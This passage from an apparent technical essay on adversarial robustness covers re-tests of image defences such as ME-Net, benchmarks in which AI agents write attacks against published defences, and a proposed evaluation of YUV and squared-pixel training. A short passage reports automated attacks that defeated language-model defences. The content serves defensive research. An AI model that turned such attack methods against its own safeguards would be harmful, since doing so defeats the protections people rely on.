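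The re-tests needed no new techniques. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without considering whether it suited their own. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and were usually close to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. In all but one case, the designers acknowledged that the attacks worked; in the other, they didn't reply.

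ME-Net, a random preprocessor, shows how a test that seems careful can fail. It drops many of an image's pixels at random, then fills the gaps by assuming that each row is roughly a mixture of a few basic rows. A network trained on these rebuilt images classifies the result. The design resembles total variation minimisation, which attackers had already defeated. ME-Net's proposers used the standard workaround, treating the preprocessor as the identity in the backward pass, and repeated the attack from several random starts. They also tried two attacks of their own, but both did worse than the standard one and so added nothing to the evidence.

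The test was flawed because it did not average the gradient over different choices of dropped pixels. Restarting the attack gave it more attempts but did not make any of its directions more reliable.

Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the published result, 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. When they averaged each gradient over 40 random choices of pixels, accuracy fell to 15%. With adversarial training added to the defence, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, whereas the same network keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone. Some of the stronger attack's advantage may come from computing 40 times as many gradients, since Gao and colleagues found that many single-draw steps can often replace averaging, but the original attack was still too weak to support the claim.

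Tramèr and colleagues also attacked ME-Net's classifier without its preprocessor and couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. An ordinary network would normally fall to about zero at this budget, so training on the rebuilt pictures seems to have made the classifier slightly more robust. Any gain from a YUV network would also have to come from training. ME-Net's gain was small, and a better attack might remove it.

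### Adaptive attacks written by AI systems

Part of the testing became automatic in 2020 with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. But a fixed set of attacks doesn't adapt to a preprocessor, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

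AI systems have since automated some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code for published image defences and asked them to write attacks. The researchers started with 211 varied papers that had public code, but most of the code wouldn't run even after a few hours of work on each, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. A defence counted as broken if the agent's attack reduced its accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy, using perturbations of at most 8/255 for colour images or 0.3 for MNIST.

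In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. In the final version, published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that the AI model Claude Opus 4 broke 30% and the strongest combination of agents broke 37%. The same combination broke 87% of a separate set of defences that researchers had rewritten as tidy teaching exercises. These appear to be the newest published scores on the benchmark, but AI models have improved a great deal since, so 37% probably understates what current agents can do.

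The other 63% are not necessarily robust. The best agent in the first version went through four stages, and most of its failures came before any real attack began:

| Stage | Defences that passed it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Running the defence correctly | 31 |
| Getting a usable gradient | 22 |
| A working one-step attack | 13 |
| A working iterative attack | 11 |

No agent in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an early release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that release. The old code protected these defences from the agents, but it wouldn't stop a person who rewrote it.

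The benchmark can also make a defence look weaker than it is. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defences, so breaking a defence in the benchmark doesn't conclusively refute the original. The threshold for counting a defence as broken, half its clean accuracy, is also close to what ordinary adversarial training achieves. The CIFAR-10 network of Ding and colleagues, with 85.4% clean and 43.2% robust accuracy, would clear it by only half a percentage point.

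The attacks in the first version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in AI model fees, so attacking all 51 once would cost less than $200. At these prices, a proposer has little excuse for omitting a first adaptive test. The hard part is now finding out why an attack failed, since a broken script and a robust defence can produce the same score. Talluri reports that an automatic screening tool was right about gradient masking in 92% of the cases it flagged, but that figure doesn't count any masked defences the tool missed.

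Recent work on language models is consistent with this. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated attack that needed few resources succeeded against four of five defences that had withstood a fixed attack. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) invented attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and the paper argues that any new defence should at least be tested against such a search. Images are easier to attack automatically. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that algorithms needing little computation, such as PGD, defeat image defences far more reliably than people do, whereas skilled people still often beat algorithms at attacking language models.

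A YUV network avoids most of the difficulties that stopped the agents, because the colour conversion has an exact gradient and anyone can train a new network with current software.

### A fair test of YUV training and squaring

Hendrycks and Gimpel originally claimed that attackers would need more visible perturbations and that accuracy on clean images would not fall. To test both claims fairly, one could train the same architecture on CIFAR-10 in several ways.

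| Network | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Trained on RGB | Baseline |
| Trained on YUV | Tests the colour conversion |
| Trained on squared RGB | Tests squaring |
| RGB network with its first layer rewritten for YUV | Checks the attack code |
| Trained on rotated YUV | Separates colour from scaling |

The rewritten network gives the same answers as the RGB baseline, so an attack on the RGB image should produce the same result for both. Any difference beyond rounding means the attack code contains a mistake.

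The rotated version deals with a subtler point. Let A be the matrix that converts RGB to YUV, and let Q be a rotation of the three resulting channels. The rotated channels QAx mix luma and chroma, so none of them stands for brightness alone. But

(QA)ᵀ(QA) = AᵀQᵀQA = AᵀA

and AᵀA is the factor by which YUV training multiplies the first layer's updates. With plain gradient descent and starting weights drawn from the same normal distribution, YUV and rotated YUV should therefore produce equally robust networks on average. Any gain over RGB would come from the way the conversion stretches the colour axes, and separating luma from chroma would contribute nothing. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescales the update to each weight separately, could treat the two versions differently, and then the comparison becomes informative.

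Each version needs its own learning rate, chosen with equal effort, and several training runs from different starting weights. If robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a gap of less than about 1.5 points could easily be chance.

The attacker changes the RGB image, the budget applies to that change, and PGD uses the gradient through the whole pipeline. For squared pixels s = x², that gradient is 2x ⊙ ∇ₛL, which is zero wherever a pixel is black. An attack that starts from the original image would never move those pixels, and most of an MNIST image is black. A random start only partly helps, because about half of the black pixels would receive a negative change and clipping would return them to zero. Using sign(∇ₛL) avoids the problem because it gives black pixels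 a usable direction and every other pixel the same direction as the exact gradient.

The budgets should run from a fraction of a brightness level up to eight levels. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network usually has almost no robust accuracy at eight levels, so a test at that budget alone would show about 0% for every version and miss a modest gain. The tester should also search for each image's smallest successful perturbation and report the median, because an average over successes alone would leave out the images that were hardest to attack.

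Tuning means trying several step sizes for each network on a set of reserved images, then doubling the number of steps until robust accuracy stops falling. A run of 1,000 steps on all 10,000 test images takes at most 10 million gradient computations, the same number as 200 passes through the 50,000 training images. It usually takes far fewer, because these networks are deterministic and the attack can drop an image as soon as it succeeds within the budget. The tester should also run AutoAttack, because its Square Attack needs no gradient and would reveal gradient masking.

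Athalye and colleagues advise combining attacks image by image, counting an image as a failure for the defence if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on 60 of 100 images, with 35 images in common. Each attack alone leaves 40% accuracy, but together they fool the network on 85 images, so the accuracy to report is 15%.

All versions should be tested on the same images, because this makes small differences easier to detect. In the web-shop study by Lin and colleagues, two diffusion purifiers each scored 90.5% on 200 clean pages, with an uncertainty interval from 86% to 94.5%. Because both processed the same pages, the interval for the difference between their scores was only plus or minus two percentage points.

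Human judges are needed to test whether the perturbations are visible. For each of several hundred randomly chosen photographs, the tester would run several attacks on each network, including some confined to luma or chroma, and keep the successful result with the smallest computed perceptual difference from the original. Every attack should use the same confidence threshold and run until it can't shrink the perturbation further. Participants would then see the original beside a second picture and say whether the two differ, without knowing which network the second picture came from. Some pairs should be identical, to measure how often people report differences that aren't there.

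The study needs about 1,100 independent judgements per network to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in "different" answers from 20% to 25%. It needs more in practice, because answers from the same person or about the same photograph tend to be similar.

### Results that would settle the question

The tester should decide in advance how large a gain would matter. One reasonable threshold is a gain of three percentage points in robust accuracy, measured at a perturbation budget where the RGB network still classifies about half of its images correctly.

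| Result for YUV | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Higher robust accuracy at equal RGB budgets, more noticeable perturbations, equal clean accuracy | Supports the original claim |
| Higher robust accuracy, but people notice no difference | A gain in robustness, but the visibility claim fails |
| Equal robust accuracy, but clearly more noticeable perturbations | Supports the visibility claim without a gain at a fixed budget |
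| No gain of three points or more, and people notice no difference | Refutes the original claim |
| A gain only when the attack runs in YUV with RGB settings | The apparent gain comes from the attack |

Refuting the claim requires precise measurements. If the estimated gain is zero with an interval of one point either way, YUV training has no useful effect, but an interval of eight points would leave the question open. The human ratings need to be similarly precise, because a small study may miss a real difference in visibility.

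The same criteria apply to squaring, but the tester should also report results separately for dark and bright photographs, because squaring affects them differently. If squaring helps only on dark photographs and does equal harm on bright ones, it has moved the weakness from one group to the other, and an attacker who can choose the photograph will choose a bright one.
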